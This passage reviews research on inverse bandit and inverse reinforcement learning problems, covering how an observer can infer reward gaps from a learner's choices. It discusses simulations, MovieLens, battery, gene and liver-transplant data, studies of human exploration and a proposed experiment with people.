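When the arms lie on a circle, a rough calculation gives a stricter limit for an observer who doesn't know the best arm. Pulling an arm at angle φ from the best adds about φ²/2 to the regret and gives evidence proportional to φ² about the direction of the weights. A demonstrator whose regret is about √T therefore provides evidence proportional to √T, so the observer's error can't shrink faster than about T^(−1/4). This matches the exponent in Guha and colleagues' upper bound, and the tradeoff between regret and accuracy is the same as with unrelated arms.

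### Tests on norm balls and film ratings

In simulations, Guha and colleagues drew 4,000 arms from the surface of each of three shapes: the ℓ2 ball (an ordinary sphere), the ℓ1 ball (which has sharp corners), and the ℓ5 ball (closer to a cube with rounded edges). They ran 100 trials for each setting, with three to six phases and three to eight features. With six to eight features, the error fell roughly as T^(−0.41) to T^(−0.49) on all three shapes.

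These results don't really test the exponent. The theorem gives T^(−1/4) for a sphere and no improvement at a corner, but the error fell about equally fast on both. The simulated sets are also sparse. On a sphere in six dimensions, the nearest of the other arms is typically about 15 degrees away, whereas the theorem requires arms closer and closer to particular positions as the tolerance shrinks.

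The simulations confirm that more features make the problem harder. On the sphere, the average relative error rose from 0.011 with three features to 0.281 with eight. With eight features, the observer was more accurate than the demonstrator on every shape, even though only the demonstrator saw the rewards. This is probably because the observer knew the best arm and its mean, while the demonstrator had to estimate them.

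Guha and colleagues ran a more realistic test with the MovieLens film ratings. They applied matrix factorisation to a sample of 6,000 users and 4,000 films to derive features for each film and weights for each user. They then simulated a recommender that chose films for a user by phased elimination, and tried to recover the user's weights from its choices. Averaged over ten users, the relative error was 0.29 with two features and 0.50 with eight.

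An error of 0.50 is large, because it means the estimated weights can be up to 30 degrees off in direction. Reporting zero for every weight would give an error of 1. The demonstrator's own error was 0.004 with two features and 0.46 with eight, so with few features most of the observer's error came from not seeing the rewards. On Amazon music reviews, the observer's error ranged from 0.13 to 0.43. In both tests the users' tastes came from real ratings, but the sequence of choices was simulated.

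### When the best arm depends on the situation

In a contextual bandit, the demonstrator sees some information about the situation, called the context, before each choice. For example, when a donor liver becomes available, doctors must choose among the waiting patients, and the best choice depends on who they are and how well the organ suits them. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) study this problem in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, assuming that the mean reward of giving an organ to a patient is a weighted sum of features such as the patient's age and blood test results.

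The observer sees the features of every option and the choices, but not the rewards. It tries to infer the true weights and how the decision-maker's beliefs about them changed over time. Hüyük and colleagues focus mostly on the beliefs because they want to describe how medical practice has evolved. The options differ each time, unlike in a linear bandit with fixed arms, so each choice shows how the decision-maker trades one feature against another.

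Their first model describes a decision-maker who learns by Bayes' rule:

1. The decision-maker's belief is a normal distribution over the possible weights.
2. For each decision, it draws a set of weights from this belief, as in Thompson sampling. It then applies the softmax rule to the mean rewards that these weights imply.
3. It receives a reward and updates its belief.

If the observer knew the rewards and the initial belief, it could calculate every later belief exactly. The estimation method therefore treats the rewards as missing data. It starts with a guess at the true weights and the initial belief, and simulates rewards that could have led to the observed choices. It then adjusts the guess to make the simulated rewards and the choices more likely, and repeats the simulation and adjustment. One sequence of decisions is enough to run the method, but the observer must specify the variance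 of the rewards and how random the softmax choices are. Guha and colleagues point out that there is no proof that the estimates are consistent.

The second model makes a weaker assumption, that beliefs usually change by small steps from one decision to the next. Because it assumes nothing about rewards or how the decision-maker learns, it can describe someone who changes their mind for any reason, such as a new guideline. However, it estimates only the beliefs and not the true weights.

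### Simulated doctors and real transplants

Hüyük and colleagues first tested the methods on simulated decision-makers, using patient and organ features from the US transplant registry. They set the true weights by regressing survival time on the features of patients who had received transplants. The table gives the total error in the eight estimated weights, averaged over five runs. Ordinary Bayesian IRL assumes that the decision-maker knows the true weights throughout.

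| Simulated decision-maker | Ordinary Bayesian IRL | Model of a Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true weights | 0.252 | 0.121 |
| Learns by posterior sampling | 0.224 | 0.149 |
| Learns by a form of UCB | 0.258 | 0.148 |
| Learns but never explores on purpose | 0.266 | 0.141 |
| Moves steadily towards the true weights | 0.266 | 0.225 |
| Learns, then partly forgets | 0.251 | 0.246 |

Assuming equal weights would give an error of 0.477. Among the learners in the table, modelling the learning helped most with those that updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and made almost no difference with the one that partly forgot what it had learned. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the results for ordinary IRL varied a lot between runs, with standard errors of up to 0.24. The first row is odd because ordinary IRL did worse there even though its assumption is correct.

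For the posterior-sampling learner, splitting the record into five periods and running ordinary IRL on each raised the average error in the estimated beliefs from 0.206 to 0.369, while the model of a Bayesian learner had an error of 0.140. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that each period has too little data, and that separate estimates ignore how similar beliefs are from one period to the next.

They then applied the second model to 2,500 real transplants from 1995 to 2020. For each transplant, they compared the recipient with two other patients on the waiting list at the time. Two blood measures, creatinine and INR (which measures clotting), became much more important in the 2000s. This fits the 2002 introduction of MELD, a liver disease severity score that gives both measures large weights. Their importance fell towards the end of the decade, as more patients received priority through exceptions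 to the score, and rose again after a cap on those exceptions in 2015.

These estimates show how doctors' priorities changed, but not what they learned from the results of transplants. The second model doesn't estimate true rewards, and Hüyük and colleagues chose not to treat survival as a reward because they would have had to assume how it affected doctors' beliefs. The changes in priorities may simply reflect doctors following new rules. Hüyük and colleagues also warn against running the method first and looking for explanations of the trends afterwards, so their suggested explanation for why a third measure, bilirubin, became important only around 2008 still needs testing.

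*IBCB* (2024) covers contextual bandits whose demonstrators update in batches. It handles both deterministic and randomised demonstrators by solving a quadratic programme. In one test of how well the recovered behaviour fitted logged choices, it scored 0.84 and Bayesian IRL scored 0.82, with overlapping margins of error.

### Learning from successive policies

In a sequential problem, an action also changes the situation the learner faces next. Someone learning to drive a racing circuit, for example, may take one corner too fast and enter the next from a bad position. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, use a similar example to explain why it is useful to observe learners. An expert driver rarely gets into dangerous situations, so an observer learns little about how to handle them.

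A learner's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) infers rewards by comparing the learner's successive policies, assuming that each improves on the last through soft policy improvement. In soft policy improvement, the learner works out the long-run value of each action under its current policy and then applies the softmax rule to those values.

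In a bandit, the long-run value of a pull is the arm's mean reward. After one improvement, the learner therefore chooses like a Boltzmann demonstrator that knows the true means. An observer who knows β can then calculate the gap between two arms' means from the odds of choosing one over the other.

In a sequential problem, the observer can infer differences in long-run value from the odds, but these include the effect of later actions. The observer can subtract this effect if it also knows the previous policy and how actions change the situation. In principle, two successive policies therefore determine the rewards, up to adjustments that add a value to each situation and subtract it again later. These adjustments don't change which behaviour is best.

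But the observer has to estimate each policy from the learner's actions, and Guha and colleagues note that the method needs several demonstrations. Jacq and colleagues report that an observer that trained on the inferred rewards could outperform the learner it had watched. However, the assumption about learning matters. In Hüyük and colleagues' contextual bandits, it amounts to assuming that choices become less random over time, and they found that the method was about as accurate there as ordinary IRL.

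### Learning from gradient steps

Ramponi and colleagues object that many learning algorithms don't improve at every step, and that people make mistakes as they learn. They assume instead that the learner adjusts its policy's parameters along the gradient, the direction in which expected reward increases fastest. The size of each step depends partly on a learning rate. A step can still make the policy worse, for example if it is too large.

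The running example shows how this reveals the gap. Suppose the learner's only parameter is the log-odds of pulling arm 1, and let p be the probability of pulling it. The gradient of the expected reward is p(1 − p)Δ, so with a learning rate η, one step changes the log-odds by

η·p(1 − p)·Δ.

If p is 0.5, η is 0.4 and the log-odds rise by 0.05, the gap is 0.05/(0.4 × 0.25), or 0.5. Adding the same amount to both means would not change the step, so the observer can infer the gap but not the means.

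For sequential problems, Ramponi and colleagues assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features. The observer fits the weights to the observed steps by least squares. The solution is unique if every change in the weights would alter at least one step, which is a full-rank condition on the gradients. If the learning rates are unknown, the method estimates them along with the weights, but it can recover the weights only up to a common factor, because doubling every rate and halving every weight would give the same predicted steps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* avoids this by assuming that the observer knows the learning rate.

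One step is enough if the observer knows the policies and gradients exactly, but estimating them can take a lot of data. In the running example, the step raises the probability of pulling arm 1 only from 0.500 to 0.512. The observer would need about 320,000 pulls from each policy to measure this change to within 10%, or about 3,200 if the learning rate were 4. The learner must also keep its policy fixed during these pulls, whereas a UCB or Thompson-sampling demonstrator may change its behaviour after every reward.

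Ramponi and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations from each policy. Observing more learning steps reduces only part of their bound. In a simulated grid world, however, observing more steps produced accurate weights with only five short demonstrations per policy. Their method also recovered the weights when the learner used algorithms that don't follow the gradient, including Q-learning. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on a gradient-following learner.

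Ramponi and colleagues also compared the two methods on two simulated robots, a jointed arm called Reacher and a one-legged robot called Hopper. Their method found useful rewards for both, though an observer trained on its Reacher rewards learned more slowly. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on Hopper. The comparison was not entirely even, because Ramponi and colleagues gave their own method a few hand-chosen features, such as the distance Hopper moved, while the other method had to learn the reward function with a neural network.

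## Have the methods worked on data, and would they work on people?

Guo and colleagues tested their elimination and UCB estimators on simulated bandits and on bandits built from battery and gene data, and the estimators worked in all of them. But every demonstrator was an algorithm, and the observer knew its rule, its settings and the mean reward of the best arm. An observer wouldn't know what rule a person follows, so these tests don't show whether the methods would work on people.

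### Two and four simulated arms

The main simulation had two arms with means of 1 and 0.5 and Gaussian rewards of variance 1. Demonstrations lasted between 500 and 5,000 rounds, with the exploration parameter α at 0.15 or 0.25. Guo and colleagues averaged 100 runs for UCB and 250 for elimination. When they plotted the squared error against the demonstrator's regret on logarithmic scales, both values of α gave roughly the same line, with a slope close to −1. Doubling the regret roughly halves the squared error, whether the extra regret comes from a longer demonstration or a larger α. This agrees with their theory for two arms.

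The simulations cover a fairly narrow range. For UCB, a calculation that ignores noise gives a regret of about 20 in the least exploratory setting and 80 in the most exploratory. Between these two settings, the standard error of the gap falls from about 0.16 to 0.08.

Some of the elimination runs were also too short for the demonstrator to finish exploring. With α = 0.25, it typically needs about 1,300 rounds to drop the worse arm. After 500 rounds it would usually still be alternating between the arms, and the observer's formula would give an estimated gap of 0.69. The formula would give the same estimate for any true gap too small for the demonstrator to have dropped an arm by then.

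With four arms, the estimates were least accurate for the arms with the largest gaps, which the demonstrator pulled least. Guo and colleagues also tried smaller gaps for longer demonstrations, setting the gap to T^(−0.05) or T^(−0.5) for a demonstration of T rounds. The error fell as T grew in both cases, and faster with T^(−0.5). But at 5,000 rounds a gap of T^(−0.5) is only 0.014, so an observer who reported no gap would be off by just that amount.

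### Batteries and genes

The battery data cover 224 charging protocols. Each protocol is an arm, and the reward is how long the battery lasts. Guo and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to each protocol's lifetimes, using a mix of real experiments and physical simulations. They then ran a UCB demonstrator on 20 protocols chosen to cover the range of lifetimes. The estimates improved as the demonstrations got longer. In another test, with α = 0.001 and a larger set of protocols, the errors fell across the set as T rose from 25,000 to 70,000. A laboratory would have to run tens of thousands of battery tests to produce such a demonstration.

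These tests used five times the rewards' standard deviation in place of √2 in the confidence width. The width was therefore about 3.5 times as large, relative to the noise, as in the two-armed simulation. For the same ratio of gap to noise, the demonstrator pulls a worse arm about 12 times as often, which makes the observer's task much easier.

Guo and colleagues also compared estimates for the same protocol in two temperature regimes. Its average lifetime was similar in both, but in the low-temperature regime it was closer to the best protocol's, and the observer's error was smaller. This fits the theory, but average lifetimes in that regime ranged only from 901 to 962, so an observer who assigned the best mean to every protocol would be off by at most 0.05 on the normalised scale.

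The gene data come from a study of which fruit-fly genes help the influenza virus replicate. Guo and colleagues sampled 100, 200 or 400 arms from 12,979 genes, always including one particular gene. The error for that gene depended little on the number of arms, as their theory predicts. In both applications, the reward distributions came at least partly from real measurements, but the sequence of choices was simulated.

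### When a robot sees the choices but not the rewards

In Chan and colleagues' assistive multi-armed bandit, a robot responds to a human demonstrator's requests without seeing the rewards. The robot tries to increase the person's total reward, which may not require accurate estimates of the means.

The robot can make the pair no-regret if the person requests the arm with the highest sample mean more often than any other. It pulls every arm on a fixed schedule that becomes sparser over time, and otherwise pulls the arm the person has requested most. The scheduled pulls ensure that the person eventually learns which arm is best, even if they would never have explored enough alone.

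The robot can do even better if it can infer the rewards from the person's requests. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the person follows the win-stay-lose-shift rule, each request reveals the previous reward, so the robot can follow the best possible bandit algorithm itself.

Chan and colleagues also prove that successful help requires informative requests. If the robot pulls a worse arm with probability at most f in a given round, the requests up to then must contain at least

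(1 − f)·log₂K − 1

bits of information about which of the K arms is best. With four arms and f = 0.1, this is 0.8 bits, compared with the 2 bits needed to identify the best arm with certainty. With two arms the bound is never positive, so it imposes no requirement.

Their experiments used simulated people, four arms with 0/1 rewards, and only 50 rounds. For each learning rule, they trained a neural network to act as the robot. The table shows how much the robot increased the total reward for each combination of the rule the person followed and the rule the robot had trained with. An "expert" already knows each arm's mean reward but sometimes picks an arm at random.

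| Person's actual rule | Robot trained with the correct rule | Robot trained with an expert | Robot trained with epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 2.13 | −3.95 | 2.13 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3.75 | −1.97 | 0.94 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.60 | −0.19 | 0.33 |
| Noisy UCB | 2.43 | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

The Gittins index rule, which is optimal for a closely related problem, had the lowest regret without help, at 3.2. With the robot, its regret rose to about 3.9 because the robot's training was imperfect. Win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of about 7.3 alone but only 3.5 with the robot. A person who does worse alone can therefore do better with help if their choices reveal more. Across a dozen variants of these rules, regret with help was lower when the first few requests were more informative (correlation −0.82).

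A robot that treated the learner as an expert was worse than no robot at all for every learning rule except noisy UCB. Assuming the wrong learning rule could also do harm, and only a robot trained with epsilon-greedy learners helped an epsilon-greedy learner. That robot also helped all the other learners except the one using the Gittins index.

In one experiment that addressed the inverse bandit problem directly, an observer watched five pulls and then calculated a probability distribution over the four means. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by the log-density it assigned to the true means, which was 0 before any pulls. An observer who knew the learning rule scored 0.95 for win-stay-lose-shift and 0.49 for epsilon-greedy, but only 0.02 for Thompson sampling and 0.03 for noisy UCB. When the observer instead assumed the demonstrator was an expert, the scores for epsilon-greedy, Thompson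 sampling and noisy UCB were negative, which is worse than not watching. Chan and colleagues list the use of simple algorithms in place of real people as a significant limitation.

### Do people explore like these algorithms?

People explore like bandit algorithms in some respects. Psychologists distinguish directed exploration, in which people favour an option because they know little about it, from random exploration, in which their choices become less predictable. UCB is a form of directed exploration, and Boltzmann choice is a form of random exploration.

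*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) measured both kinds of exploration with the Horizon Task. Participants chose between two options that paid points. The experimenters dictated the first four choices to control how much participants knew about each option, then allowed either one free choice or six. When participants had six free choices ahead of them instead of one, they favoured the less familiar option more and chose less predictably. Guo and colleagues' UCB demonstrator also explores more when it plans for more rounds, but its choices don't become random.

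Gershman (2017), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, separates UCB from Thompson sampling by how uncertainty affects choices. Under UCB, greater uncertainty about one arm makes that arm more attractive. Under Thompson sampling, greater total uncertainty makes the person less sensitive to the believed gap. Gershman found both effects in people, and a mixture of the two rules fitted best. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* gives the probability of choosing arm 1 under this mixture as

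p₁ = Φ(w₁D + w₂(s₁ − s₂) + w₃D/√(s₁² + s₂²)).

As before, D is the believed gap, and s₁ and s₂ are the uncertainties about the two arms. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ differ from person to person. An observer who knew the weights, the uncertainties and the choice probability could solve for D. But if a person's choices followed only the third term, with w₃ = 0.6, an observer who assumed exact Thompson sampling, with w₃ = 1, would underestimate every believed gap by 40%.

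Other studies have found further components of exploration. Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023), in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, report that 985 people used a mixture of directed, random and undirected exploration. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* uses a model that combines Thompson sampling with a bonus for new options and, as in epsilon-greedy, occasional choices that ignore value. This model predicted people's choices best in an earlier comparison.

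People don't always seek out uncertain options either. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that they usually do, but avoid them when overall uncertainty is highest. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave the same people three bandit tasks. On average, participants favoured uncertain arms in two tasks and avoided them in the third, where four arms had constantly changing means. Someone who avoids uncertainty may abandon the better arm after an unlucky start. An observer who assumed UCB would then conclude that the other arm was better, and would misread the lack of further pulls of the abandoned arm as evidence of a large gap between them.

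A person's rule may also change from one occasion to the next. Witte and colleagues tested 175 people twice, six weeks apart. The consistency of their measure of directed exploration was 0.30 in the Horizon Task and about 0.51 in the other two tasks, where 1 is perfect consistency. The measure in the Horizon Task also correlated only weakly with the measure in the other two (0.12 and 0.17). How often people switched arms was more stable than any of the fitted parameters. An observer who learned a person's exploration rule in one task therefore couldn't safely use it in another.

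### Most studies of people make the opposite inference

In these experiments, researchers know the rewards each person received and use them to estimate how the person learns, whereas the observer in the inverse bandit problem knows how the demonstrator learns and uses that to estimate the rewards. Evidence that a learning model fits people well therefore doesn't show that an observer could use the model to recover rewards they can't see.

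The standard model in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* shows what the observer might confuse. Each arm has a value x, which starts at zero. After a pull that gives reward r, the value of that arm moves part of the way towards βr:

new x = (1 − η)·old x + ηβr.

Here η is the learning rate and β is the person's sensitivity to reward. The person then applies the softmax rule to the values. Since r appears only in the product βr, an observer who knows neither r nor β can't tell large rewards from a high β, as with Boltzmann choice. Researchers who know the rewards can estimate β.

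The learning rate is easier to separate in principle. After one reward, x depends only on the product ηβr, but after further rewards it no longer does. Suppose a person tries one of two arms three times in a row and it pays 1 each time.

| Learning rate η | Sensitivity β | x after one reward | x after three rewards | Chance of choosing the arm next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 85% |
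| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 2.31 | 91% |

Even 100 choices made in exactly this state wouldn't reliably distinguish 85% from 91%. An observer who can't see the rewards also wouldn't know that the arm gave a reward three times.

Researchers check for this kind of confusion with parameter recovery. They simulate choices using known parameters, fit the model to those choices, and compare the estimates with the original values. Witte and colleagues did this and could recover all the parameters reasonably well, though less well in the Horizon Task. However, in one of the two-armed tasks, they found a correlation of −0.79 between sensitivity to value and random exploration.

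The mixture formula suggests why, since a change in the believed gap affects the choice through w₁ + w₃/√(s₁² + s₂²). If total uncertainty hardly varies, a higher w₁ can make up for a lower w₃. This happened even though the rewards were known. The gap multiplies this whole expression, so if the rewards are unknown, the observer can't separate the gap's size from the weights either.

### What goes wrong if the observer assumes the wrong rule

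An observer who mistakes the UCB demonstrator in the running example for an elimination demonstrator doubles arm 2's confidence width of 0.545 and estimates a gap of 1.09, when the true gap is 0.5. A longer demonstration wouldn't correct the error, because the estimate would converge to 1.0.

Here the observer might notice the mistake, because a best mean of 0.75 would give arm 2 a mean of −0.34, which is impossible for 0/1 rewards. But in the three-armed example, the same formula gives arm 3, with 214 pulls, a gap of 0.59 instead of 0.25. Its estimated mean would be 0.16, which is possible and so would not reveal the mistake.

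Occasional random choices would cause a different error. Suppose a person follows UCB but picks an arm at random in one round out of twenty. After about 500 rounds, the random choices alone produce more pulls of arm 2 than UCB requires. By round 10,000, the person has pulled arm 2 about 275 times and the UCB estimator gives a gap of 0.22, which would fall to 0.08 after 100,000 rounds. An observer who knew about the random choices could instead estimate the gap at around round 500, when arm 2 has been pulled about 38 times, but later choices would add almost no information about it.

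### An experiment with people

To test the methods on people, researchers would have to know the true rewards but hide them from the observer. Nobody knows the true rewards behind real records, such as those of the liver transplants that Hüyük and colleagues studied. Existing laboratory tasks have known rewards, but the runs are often too short to distinguish arms with similar mean rewards. In the version of the Horizon Task in *Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking*, each game has 5 or 10 choices, rewards have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the arms' mean rewards differ by 4 to 30 points. Even after five pulls of each arm, the difference between the sample means has a standard error of 5.1 points, which is larger than the smallest true difference.

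A better test would use longer games with fixed means. Witte and colleagues' task with changing means lasted 200 rounds, so people can manage games of that length. If a person pulled the worse arm 20 times and the better one 180 times, an analyst who saw all the rewards could estimate the gap between their means with a standard error of about 1.9 points, which would be enough to tell a gap of 4 points from one of 12.

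Each participant could play several games with different gaps in one session. Researchers would use the choices and rewards from some games to estimate the participant's exploration rule. They would then fix the rule and give the observer only the choices from the remaining games. The observer would estimate each gap before seeing its true value.

Two baselines would help in judging the results. One ignores the choices and always reports the average gap from the first set of games. The other is a simple regression, fitted to the same games, that predicts gaps from pull counts. If a detailed learning model didn't beat the regression, its assumptions about how people explore wouldn't have helped.

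The experiment should also double all the payouts in some games. If participants judge points relative to the other payouts in the game, their choices might stay the same, and then the observer couldn't recover the gap in points.

The estimates are harder to check when the rewards are a matter of taste. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone trying different desk arrangements, where only that person experiences the reward. Researchers could ask how much money the person would want to use a less preferred arrangement, and compare the answers with the differences in reward inferred from their earlier choices.
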